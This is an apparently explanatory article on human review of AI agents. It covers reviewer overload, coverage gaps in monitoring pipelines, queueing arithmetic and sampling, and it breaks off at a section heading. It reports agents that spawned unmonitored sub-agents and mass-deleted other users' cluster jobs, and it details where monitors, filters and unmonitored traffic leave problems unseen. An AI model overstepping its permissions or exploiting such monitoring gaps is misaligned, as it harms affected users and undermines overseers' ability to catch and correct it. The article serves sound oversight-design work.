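# Reviewer overload and gaps in evaluation coverage in AI oversight teams

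## What human reviewers of AI systems do, and what coverage means

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to check whether an AI system behaves acceptably and to step in when it does not. A reviewer is a person who examines a system's outputs, actions, test results or alerts and decides what should happen next. An oversight team consists of reviewers and the people who direct them, and is responsible for examining a system before or during its use.

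Much of this work now concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps (running code, editing files, sending messages) without a person directing each step. Testing an agent before release does not establish how it will behave afterwards, because developers build agents to be flexible and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions one might take. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that thorough testing of many-step behaviour costs more than most organisations using agents can afford. People must therefore keep examining agents while they run.

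*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) divides the oversight of a running system into monitoring it for failures and intervening, which can mean overruling a decision, changing an input or handing the matter to somebody else. The paper takes four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted or drunk reviewer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. A heavy workload particularly threatens knowledge and self-control. An expert who has forty seconds to review a long transcript may not find out what happened in it, even if they know the field well.

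### Four kinds of review work

The earliest kind of review is testing before release. Evaluators give a model questions or staged scenarios to learn what it can do, such as help with hacking, or whether it lies or does things nobody assigned. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of models and examined OpenAI's Astra before its public release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and the outside tests of GPT-5 ranged from deception to planning laboratory work.

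Once a system is in use, reviewers respond to alerts. A monitor, usually a separate AI model, reads transcripts of an agent's work and flags anything that may need attention. A person then reads the flagged transcript, judges whether the activity is worrying and chooses a response. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this arrangement for the agents that AI companies use in their own work. "Offline" means the review happens after the agent has acted. At Anthropic, researchers read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) a week, according to the company's April 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model.

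Approval work has a different timing, because the agent stops and waits. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the usual form, an approval gate, in which software classifies each action the agent proposes and pauses the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) explains that a preset rule may trigger the pause, or something unusual during the run, such as mounting costs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user, who looks at what the agent has done and lets it continue if the alarm was false. In that case the reviewer is the user, not a member of a dedicated safety team. Code review is also approval work. At Anthropic, people read code before it enters the company's shared codebases.

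The remaining kind of review is outside assessment of a whole company and its safeguards. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR studied whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and confidential information about how the company used and monitored them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that such outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes but do not replace them.

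### The path of an item

An agent cleaning up after its own work on a shared computing cluster might delete other people's jobs. The incident has to pass through several stages before the oversight team can deal with it, and it can be dropped at any of them.

The first step is observation, which requires a record of the deletion that a monitor or a person can see. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a real case of this type. One employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by Anthropic's offline monitoring. The employee's agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the deletion from the damage.

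If the record exists, a reviewer sees it only if a monitor flags it and the flag isn't filtered out. Many flags are false positives, meaning the flagged items turn out to be harmless, so a company may put a filter between the monitor and the reviewer. The filter can also discard correct flags. One such filter at Anthropic discards 95% of what the monitor flags. The April report mentions two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently mass-deleted cluster jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filter favours behaviour on the company's list of high-risk pathways.

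The remaining items join a queue. Those still waiting for a reviewer make up the backlog, and the team triages them, sorting them by urgency or risk to decide which ones a person reads and when. The effect of a delay depends on the kind of work. Work that requires prior approval cannot proceed until someone reviews it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, reports that some high-risk training environments would stay paused until people could review them by hand. With offline alerts, the deletion has already happened, and a delay gives the agent time to do it again. Items low in the order may never be reviewed.

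The catch rate is the share of real problems that a reviewer finds in the items they read. It falls when reviewers rush or see too little context. OpenAI found that in long sessions, each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A reviewer who sees only a delete command, without the steps that led to it, may be unable to tell whether it was a mistake or a routine task.

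The reviewer then decides whether to dismiss the item, block or reverse the action, or escalate it to someone with more authority or knowledge. Even a correct decision needs follow-up. At Anthropic, staff use the internal messaging system to report strange behaviour and weigh how much effort an investigation deserves. They are less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well these investigations catch misaligned models or find fixes. Dropping a problem at this stage is a failure of oversight but not of coverage, because someone did find the problem.

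### Coverage as a chain

Coverage is the share of the behaviour or risks needing examination that people examine well enough to find a problem. Because an item has to get through every stage up to the reading, the rates multiply:

coverage = share observed × share flagged × share read × catch rate

A hypothetical team observes 90% of an agent's activity. Its monitors flag 80% of the problems in that activity, and its reviewers read 70% of the flags and catch 85% of the problems they read. If these rates apply evenly, then out of 1,000 problems the team observes 900, flags 720, reads 504 and catches about 428.

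| Stage | Rate | Problems remaining | Problems lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Flagged | 80% | 720 | 180 |
| Read | 70% | 504 | 216 |
| Caught | 85% | 428 | 76 |

The team finds about 43% of the problems, even though none of the four rates looks alarming. Perfect reading would raise that to only about 50%, because nearly half the problems never reach a reader.

The multiplication assumes that problems are as common in the activity nobody observes as in the rest, and as common among unread flags as among those people read. Real problems may well cluster. If half of them fell in the unobserved tenth of activity, the same team would find about 24% of all problems. Good triage raises coverage. If the 70% of flags that people read contained 95% of the flagged problems, coverage would be about 58%.

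In its April report, Anthropic relies on something close to the even-spread assumption. It treats its unmonitored traffic as similar to a fixed reduction in what its monitors detect, because it thinks the model is unlikely to exploit the gaps in monitoring. Anthropic may be right about the model, but problems can be concentrated in unmonitored traffic without anyone intending it. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating in August all happened on a type of traffic of which the company monitored 0.2%.

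The rates also depend on one another. Suppose reviewers can read 700 flags a week and 1,000 arrive, which gives the 70% above. The team then installs a more sensitive monitor, which flags 95% of the observed problems instead of 80% but produces 2,000 flags a week. Reviewers still read 700, which is now only 35% of the flags, so without better triage, coverage falls to about 25%.

Coverage in release testing similarly depends, in turn, on the share of relevant risks for which a test exists, the share of planned tests that the evaluators have time and access to run, and the share of results that somebody reads correctly.

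### Three forms of coverage gap

The coverage gap is everything that coverage leaves out: behaviour that nobody observed or tested, behaviour that was recorded but that no person read, and behaviour that a person read too poorly to find the problem. In the worked example, these account for 100, 396 and 76 of the 572 missed problems. The 396 unread problems include both those the monitor failed to flag and those it flagged but nobody opened.

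Reviewers are overloaded when more work keeps arriving than they can read well. A busy afternoon does not count if the team catches up the next morning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that organisations set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. The same gate can send reviewers far less work than that limit or far more, depending on its settings. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second has more oversight but a worse outcome.

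When volume exceeds what a team can handle, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) predicts that reviewers will skim, queues will stall or teams will weaken the gate. Skimming leads to poor reading, a stalled queue leaves flags unread, and a weakened gate means fewer problems are flagged. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, with approvals continuing under little scrutiny. Poor reading is therefore the hardest gap to notice from outside, because the records show a completed review.

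Items can also go unread or be read badly for reasons other than overload. A monitor can miss a problem because its designers didn't anticipate it, and a rested reviewer with plenty of time can lack the expertise to see what is wrong.

Behaviour usually goes unobserved or untested for reasons other than reviewer overload, such as a missing test. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing pre-release tests had not captured, and it paused access to the model. Even a careful reading of all those test results would not have revealed the failures.

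Coverage can also fail because a control is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting that disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons filters from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The setting also disabled the logging of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic later ran a model over the stored conversations. After it excluded those from its own teams and from people deliberately testing the safeguards, 62 flagged transcripts remained. Staff read all of them and found no clearly concerning misuse. More reviewers would have closed this gap sooner only if one of them had happened to check the setting.

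Missing access is harder to classify. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, but SecureBio received four, having already reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR reports that, according to the standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A larger team might have done more in four days, so capacity plays some part. But OpenAI set the window, and extra staff cannot run a test that needs three weeks of access. METR's company assessment was limited in a different way, because participants could withdraw silently and redact non-public information.

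Overload is a plausible cause of a missed problem if competent reviewers would have found it with more hours of reading and the same tests, monitors and access. If they would still have missed it, hiring more reviewers addresses the wrong cause. Overload can still contribute indirectly, when people who spend their days on alerts have no time to write new tests or check that the monitors are running.

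### What kinds of evidence exist

A direct measurement would send known problems through a working oversight team and count how many pass from each stage to the next. Companies do part of this by placing items with a known problem in the normal flow of work, called seeded cases, or by running constructed transcripts through the monitor alone. GovAI asks them to publish figures that closely match these stages: the share of activity monitored, the share of constructed attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection. It knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring, and it judges that outsiders cannot tell from public information how effective either system is overall.

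Academic research has not filled the gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Several of the works that describe overload most clearly have not been tested on people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports modelling results, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* presents its saving of reviewers' attention as a design claim, without measuring how long reviewers spend, how closely they read or what defects they miss.

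The rest of the evidence is less direct. Queueing theory can be used to work out what must happen to a backlog under stated assumptions, whoever the reviewers are. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of fatigue or time pressure, but usually on people doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or two. Hospitals and software companies have long records of professionals answering alerts and reading code, where the work has real consequences but the material differs from what reviewers of AI systems read. Companies' incident reports cover the relevant teams and systems, but the companies choose what goes into them. In surveys and interviews, reviewers describe their own workload, and their accounts may differ from logs of what they read.

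## The arithmetic of queues, sampling and missed problems

### Utilisation and waiting time

A team can use queueing theory to predict delay from the number of cases arriving per hour, the number of reviewers and the time a review takes. Together these give utilisation, which is the work arriving per hour divided by the work the team can do per hour. Six reviewers who take an average of 30 minutes per case can finish 12 cases an hour, so if 10 cases arrive each hour, utilisation is 10/12, or 83%.

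A queue can form in such a team even when arrivals stay below 12 an hour, because cases arrive unevenly and take unequal amounts of time. Reviewers with nothing to read during a quiet half hour cannot save that time for a busy one. Cases then wait, and the team can clear them only with the capacity that new arrivals leave spare. That spare capacity is two cases an hour when 10 arrive and 0.6 when 11.4 arrive, so a backlog of any given size takes more than three times as long to clear at the higher rate.

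This calculation usually uses the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that every reviewer is busy when a new case arrives. If λ is the number of arrivals per hour, μ the number of cases one reviewer can finish per hour and c the number of reviewers, then utilisation is ρ = λ/(cμ) and the average number of busy reviewers is a = λ/μ.

B = (a^c / c!) ÷ (1 − ρ)

P(wait) = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B)

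mean wait = P(wait) ÷ (cμ − λ)

An appendix to *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026), a paper about running language models over wireless networks, derives these expressions. It also gives the chance that a case waits longer than w hours as P(wait) × e^(−(cμ − λ)w).

When 10 cases an hour reach the team of six, a case has a 59% chance of waiting, and the mean wait before anyone starts on a case is about 18 minutes. At 11.4 cases an hour, a 14% increase, the mean wait is about 87 minutes, almost five times as long.

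| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Cases waiting over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1 minute | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 67% | 4 minutes | 0.5% |
| 10 | 83% | 18 minutes | 8% |
| 11 | 92% | 47 minutes | 29% |
| 11.4 | 95% | 87 minutes | 48% |
| 11.8 | 98% | 4 hours 46 minutes | 78% |

At 12 or more arrivals an hour, the wait never settles at an average. At 13, the backlog grows by about one case an hour, or 40 in a working week. Because waits rise so steeply near the limit, adding capacity there also shortens them sharply. At 11.4 arrivals an hour, a seventh reviewer would cut the wait from 87 minutes to about 12.

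Whether an 87-minute wait matters depends on what happens in the meantime. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the same queueing model to actions that agents refer to a person for review. It compares the expected wait with how long the action can still be undone without mounting losses. If the wait is longer, review comes too late even though the queue is stable. The framework then requires the organisation to add reviewers, refer fewer actions, block that type of action or treat unanswered requests as refused. An organisation therefore needs to know how many reviewers will be on duty before it chooses the rule for referring actions.

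A team's average wait can pass this test even when many of its cases start too late. If an action is reversible for an hour, the team receiving 10 cases an hour passes with its average wait of 18 minutes, but it starts 8% of cases after the hour is up.

### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), that any reviewer can take any case, and that these conditions last long enough for average waits to level off. A team that starts each morning with an empty queue would not reach the longest waits in the table within a day. Most other departures from these assumptions make real waits longer.

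Specialisation can lengthen waits even when utilisation stays the same. If three of the six reviewers handle only cybersecurity and the other three only biology, and each group receives five cases an hour, utilisation is still 83% but the mean wait rises from 18 minutes to 42, because a biology reviewer may be idle while cybersecurity cases wait.

Uneven review times also matter. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people checking AI-generated drafts as a queue with a single server, and finds that the mean wait is the product of three terms:

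mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × mean review time

Here v is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. An exponential distribution has v = 1, which makes the middle term 1. If nine transcripts in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes three and a half hours, the middle term is 2.5, so the wait is two and a half times as long at the same utilisation. A manager who plans from the average review time alone would miss this increase, because the average is still 30 minutes.

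The most serious departure for AI oversight is probably that alerts come in related bursts. One faulty agent, or one change to a monitor, can set off dozens of flags within minutes. If 60 extra flags reach the team of six at once, they need 30 reviewer-hours of reading, or five hours for the whole team if nothing else arrives. With 10 ordinary cases still arriving each hour, the team can handle only two extra flags an hour, so clearing the burst takes 30 working hours. At 11.4 ordinary cases an hour, it takes 100. If flags also arrive at night and nobody reads them until morning, every day begins with a burst. Reviewers can clear a burst faster if they recognise that the flags share a cause and deal with them together.

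*Flow-by-Flow* bounds the backlog without assuming anything about randomness. If arriving work exceeds the team's capacity by at most B hours in total over any run of consecutive periods, the backlog never rises more than B hours above its starting level. Teams can therefore absorb bursts of a known size, but if average inflow exceeds capacity, the backlog grows without limit.

Erlang C also assumes that every case stays in the queue until somebody reads it. *M/M/c Queues and the Poisson Clumping Heuristic* (2019), a mathematical note, compares it with Erlang A, a variant in which customers give up after a while. A review queue behaves like Erlang A when old flags expire or a new day's alerts push them off the screen. Such a queue never grows without limit, even when flags arrive faster than the team can read them, so a level backlog doesn't prove that the team is keeping up. With 15 arrivals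 an hour and a capacity of 12, at least one flag in five leaves unread.

### Rare harms and false positives

So far this section has taken the arrival rate as given. In monitoring, it depends mostly on how often the monitor flags harmless material, because harmful material is rare.

Suppose people hold a million conversations a day with a model, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor detects 94% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 94 correct flags and 9,999 false positives, a total of 10,093, so reviewers read about 107 flags for each harmful conversation flagged. At five minutes per flag, the review takes 841 hours a day, or about 140 people with six productive hours each.

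Staffing depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, which sounds negligible when a developer quotes it as a percentage. A monitor that caught 99% of harmful conversations would add only five flags a day. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 1,100 flags a day, which 15 people could read.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers agree on what counts as harmful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* tested a related kind of agreement by having three language-model personas, each with a different attitude to risk, judge 125 proposed agent actions. The cautious persona rated 45 of them safe, while the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. The personas are stand-ins for people, and the actions were deliberately difficult. Still, two teams could review the same queue and disagree about how many flags are false positives.

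### Four responses to excess work

A team with more flags than it can read carefully can let some wait, skip some, rush through them all, or raise the monitor's flagging threshold. For example, a team might get 800 flags a day, 80 of them real problems, and be able to read 400 carefully, catching 90% of the real problems among those it reads.

| Response | Real problems found that day | What happens to the others |
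|---|---|---|
| Wait | 36 | 40 stay in a backlog that grows by 400 flags a day; reviewers misread 4 |
| Skip half at random | 36 | 40 go unread for good; reviewers misread 4 |
| Hurry, with a 60% catch rate | 48 | reviewers misread 32 |
| Raise the threshold, keeping 60 real problems among 400 flags | 54 | the monitor no longer flags 20; reviewers misread 6 |

Letting flags wait makes sense when the excess is temporary or the agent has stopped until somebody answers. Otherwise, the team eventually ends up skipping flags anyway. After a week of the daily excess above, the newest flag would wait behind several days of reading, and a team that wants to respond to current events will start leaving old flags unread.

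Hurrying can be the right choice, because the number of problems found is proportional to the number of items read multiplied by the catch rate. Reading 800 items at a 60% catch rate finds 48 problems, while reading 400 at 90% finds 36. If the catch rate falls to 40%, reading all 800 finds only 32. The break-even catch rate is 45%, half the careful rate, because the team reads twice as many items. This arithmetic doesn't predict what a real team's catch rate would be, though research that *Flow-by-Flow* cites found that patent examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more.

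There are two more reasons not to hurry. First, the team can use triage to choose which flags to read carefully. If the 400 flags it reads contain more than two thirds of the real problems, careful reading finds more of them than hurrying through every flag and catching 60% of the problems. Second, missed problems may create work later. *Queue & AI* counts the human time for a task as the checking plus any later correction or repair. If careful reading takes 30 minutes per flag and hurried reading takes 15, but hurrying misses three more problems in every hundred flags, hurrying stops saving time overall once the average missed problem takes more than about eight hours to fix.

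Raising the threshold found more problems than any other option in the table, but only because the example assumes that the monitor ranks real problems well. If its scores were no better than chance, the higher threshold would keep 40 real problems and the team would find 36, as with random skipping. A team could also find the same 54 problems by leaving the threshold alone and reading only the 400 highest-scoring flags. The other 400 would then stay in the records as unread flags, which anyone checking coverage later could count and sample, whereas a higher threshold would keep them out of the queue.

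*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore reaches the minimum after 65 reviews. The simulation tests different thresholds on the 125 actions with this reviewer and counts how many dangerous actions get through.

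| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse in all three cases, because harmless actions used up attention before the reviewer reached some of the dangerous ones. The paper states that this pattern follows from the assumed decline in reliability, which nobody has measured for agent approvals. The pattern also depends on the order of review. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, extra low-risk ones would come at the end and, under the model's formula, could not reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. Offline alerts can be sorted this way, but approval requests allow less sorting because an agent is waiting for each answer.

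### Oversight saturation

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls it oversight saturation when agents act faster and at greater scale than the people overseeing them can follow. Activity compounds with the number of agents. Scrutiny then weakens as reviewers over-trust the system, tire, disengage or gradually lose the skills they need. According to the framework, scrutiny can weaken for a long time before any particular failure gets through.

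Queue statistics can hide overload. Suppose a team of six reviewers can carefully read 12 cases an hour but receives 15. Utilisation is 125%, and the backlog should grow without end. But if the reviewers cut their reading time from 30 minutes to 20, they can finish 18 an hour. Utilisation at that pace is 83%, and the mean wait is about 12 minutes. The wait was 18 minutes when the team received 10 cases an hour and read them carefully, so a dashboard that tracked only delay would show an improvement.

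So the review time in the utilisation formula has to be the time a careful reading takes, not the time reviewers currently spend. Teams can measure it by having people read a sample of cases without time pressure. When load exceeds the limit, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slowing the agents down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Slowing or pausing agents reduces the rate at which cases arrive for review, which few of the usual remedies do.

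### What a random sample of unread items can show

A team that leaves items unread can still estimate what it is missing by reading some of them at random. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of items, and a reviewer who reads such an item recognises the behaviour with catch rate s. Each random reading then finds it with probability ps, and for n readings

chance of finding at least one case = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

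If careful readers find no cases of a behaviour in n items, then by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 3/n of all items. For rare behaviour, 3/n is approximately the frequency at which a sample of n items would have only a 5% chance of containing no cases. If readers catch only a fraction s of the cases they see, the limit rises to 3/(ns).

If the team that skips 400 flags a day reads 300 of the skipped flags, chosen at random, and finds no real problems, the share of real problems among the skipped flags is probably below 1%. That still allows up to four missed problems a day, or nearly seven if readers catch only 60% of the real problems they read. If they find three problems in the 300, the estimated share is 1%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, before any correction for problems the readers missed.

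Sampling works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 items, reviewers need to read about 300,000 items if they catch every case, or about 500,000 if they catch 60% of cases. At five minutes per item, that would take roughly 17 people a year, or 28 at the lower catch rate. A team that reads fifty random transcripts a week covers 2,600 a year, which gives it less than a 3% chance of encountering the behaviour. Finding no cases in a year at that rate is weak evidence against any behaviour rarer than one case in several hundred.

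The sample size needed depends on how rare the behaviour is and hardly at all on total traffic. Reviewing 300,000 conversations supports the same claim about how often the behaviour occurs whether a system handles ten million conversations or a billion, so sampling is one of the few forms of review that need not grow with use. However, the number of people harmed does grow with use, so a frequency that was tolerable in a small trial may not be at a thousand times the volume.

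### Why clustered problems break the formula

The formula treats every reading as an independent draw. Picking single items at random from the whole period comes close to this, even if the problems are clustered. Teams often pick items in groups instead, because a transcript is easier to understand alongside the others from the same session.

Suppose a million items come from 10,000 sessions of 100 items each, and ten items are bad. Reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions in full, which gives them 300,000 items but, for detection, only 3,000 independent readings. If the ten bad items are in ten different sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 97%, close to what the formula predicts. If all ten come from one agent that malfunctioned in one session, the chance is 30%.

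Problems also cluster in time. A clean sample from September, however large, provides little evidence about a fault that an update introduced in October. Sampling also misses any activity that was not recorded.

Missed problems can also cluster. A catch rate of 60% might mean either that reviewers have a 60% chance of noticing any given problem, or that they always recognise six kinds of problem in ten and never recognise the other four. In the first case, 500,000 readings give a 95% chance of finding the one-in-100,000 behaviour. In the second, if nobody knows which kind the behaviour is, the chance cannot exceed 60%, no matter how much the team reads. More reading helps with lapses of attention, but if reviewers lack the skill to recognise a problem, the team needs a different reader.

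One benefit of clustering is that a reviewer who finds a bad item is likely to find more problems by reading the rest of that session, or other work by the same agent, than by drawing another item at random.

### The argument for capping inflow

Hiroki Naito, who runs a company that sells advice on AI governance, draws a more radical conclusion from the limits on reviewers' time. *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, starts from three premises: people remain legally liable for what AI systems produce, a person can check only so much in an hour, and commercial pressure pushes output beyond that amount. Naito argues that review then becomes nominal, and that institutions should restrict output because the law fixes liability and biology limits how fast people can check. He proposes a hard limit on the cases one person may approve per day, a ban on approving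 items in batches, an enforced delay before the approval button works, and limits on how much of a process AI may handle. A later version of the paper calls restricting output the "sole variable available" for keeping expected losses bounded.

*Flow-by-Flow*, Naito's follow-up paper, turns this into a condition. If V is the number of outputs needing review, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' available time, proper review requires

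V × L ≤ C

When the left side is larger, some outputs go unread or all of them are read less thoroughly. If V × L grows by a constant percentage each year while hiring adds a constant number of reviewers, load will eventually exceed capacity, however much slack there was at the start. With load growing by 30% a year and otherwise fixed capacity, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the remaining time, and stopping growth removes the deadline. On this reasoning, most proposed remedies only delay the overload, and preventing it requires a limit on growth.

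The mathematics in *Flow-by-Flow* is correct, and the paper calls it elementary. How much it proves about AI oversight depends on whether its premises hold there. The paper concerns patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anybody may submit material and the institution cannot control how much arrives. It explicitly excludes cases such as a hospital's fixed staff using AI for diagnosis, where the institution controls the caseload. A company that runs agents internally is closer to the hospital because it decides how many agents to run. It can impose a cap more easily than a patent office can, although competition may discourage it from doing so. A chatbot open to the public is closer to the patent office.

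A cap on reviewers' workload also has different effects in different settings. In patent examination, it protects the quality of each review, but the backlog may keep growing, and applicants have no patent while they wait. In offline monitoring, the agent has already acted by the time a flag arrives, so capping the number of flags people read only leaves more of them unread. A safety team would have to cap the agents' activity instead. With approval gates, capping review also caps activity, provided that the agent cannot proceed without an answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such limits already tie what an agent does to the speed of the people overseeing it.

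*Flow-by-Flow* simulates its own design, which combines a limit on submissions with a score that makes long and complex submissions more costly to file. Under its assumed ranges, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. If submitters learned to defeat the score within about six years, the design outlasted stronger review in fewer than half of the runs. Even with both measures, half of demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year of the median run, so someone would have had to choose which submissions to turn away. Naito presents these figures as consequences of the assumptions, not forecasts, and describes the design as a way to gain time.

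### Whether triage and automated review can keep pace

Software may reduce how much reviewers have to read. In a study called READY, summarised in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but to reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system therefore needed about a quarter less review. If load grew by 30% a year, a reduction of that size would postpone overload by about 13 months.

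A second automated check can help far more in the monitoring example. Suppose it passes on 80% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false positives. The 10,093 daily flags fall to about 575, which eight people can read instead of 140. But the check also filters out 19 harmful conversations a day that a person would otherwise have seen. Real filters may do worse, since harmless conversations that set off the first monitor because they resemble harmful ones may set off the second too.

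Somebody must check the AI filter, but they can read a sample of its discards instead of every item. Naito is therefore only partly right to object that if a person is accountable, verifying the AI brings back the work it was meant to save. In the example, about one in 500 of the discarded flags is real, so around 1,500 careful readings of random discards have a 95% chance of exposing at least one mistake. Those readings take 125 hours. If readers catch only 60% of the mistakes they see, the team needs about 2,500 readings. The team has to repeat the check whenever the filter, the model or the pattern of use changes, but it still takes a small fraction of the reading that the filter saves every day. Like any sample, it misses rare failures and failures the readers cannot recognise.

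Growth is a harder problem for the reply. If volume grows by 30% a year, the share of conversations that people read must fall by 23% a year to keep human reading constant. Better filters can manage this for a while by removing false positives, but they cannot remove real problems. If harmful conversations stay at one in 10,000, the 100 a day will grow to more than 575 in the seventh year, and even a perfect filter will then send the eight reviewers more than they can read. Naito makes a related point about approvals. If applications triple and better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

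Whether a cap becomes necessary therefore depends on whether harm per conversation, or per agent action, falls fast enough to offset the growth in use. Prevention directly reduces the rate of harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people need not check every action if automated checks and restricted permissions keep consequential activity within what people can assess. It offers no data, but the mechanism is simple. An agent that lacks permission to delete other people's jobs produces no such deletions to review, however much it is used. Limiting output is therefore not the only option left, since teams can also prevent harm, change what the monitor flags and change how long each review takes.

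Naito's case is strongest where better filters and tighter permissions have not yet worked. These take time to build, and in the meantime the excess either piles up visibly or is hidden by hurried reading. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the visible backlog by assigning each task sent to a human review centre a labour cost and a congestion penalty, which can rise faster than the queue itself. A temporary limit on agent activity stops both problems from growing, and a team can lift it once reviewers again have enough hours to read carefully.

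## Experiments on reviewers who are tired, hurried or rarely find anything

A queueing model takes the catch rate as given. Experiments can measure it and how much it changes when people have been reviewing for a long time, rarely find anything, hurry, or see a machine's opinion before forming their own. Most of this research uses images. Experiments on people who check the work of language models are newer, and few vary the reviewers' workload or how often the model errs.

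### Attention over a long watch

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, describe the experiments that followed. Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts for such work. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging the observers to concentrate had no effect.

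Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* (2026) that researchers still disagree about why detection falls. An observer may become worse at telling a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking. Klein and Feltmate trace a long dispute between the first two explanations, and point out that an observer who stops looking produces data resembling a mixture of both. The right remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer whose mind has wandered needs a break, while one who has become reluctant to report may need clearer instructions about how much doubt justifies escalation.

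A study of professionals at work found no such decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the decisions of 360 specialists who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. The share of cancers they found did not change measurably over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds at the start to 55 by the 200th. The share of women they recalled for further tests also fell, from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

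This result does not rule out a modest decline. The 95% range for the change in the odds of detecting a cancer is from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise for every five further cases. Over 200 cases, that compounds to between a 21% fall and a 3% rise. The specialists could also set their own pace and take breaks whenever they liked, unlike Mackworth's observers.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of whether performance declines over time in real work, and their results conflict. One found a decline among radar operators after 30 to 45 minutes, and another found none among 16 operators. Airport screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes detected as many simulated threats as colleagues on 20-minute shifts. In Norway, 148 radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers by the hundredth case in a session, but raised 19% fewer false alarms.

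The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses that the signal in classic laboratory tasks appears only briefly, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A stored transcript also stays in view, but someone who watches an agent live, with a few seconds to stop a harmful action, has a task closer to Mackworth's clock test.

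### Problems that seldom appear

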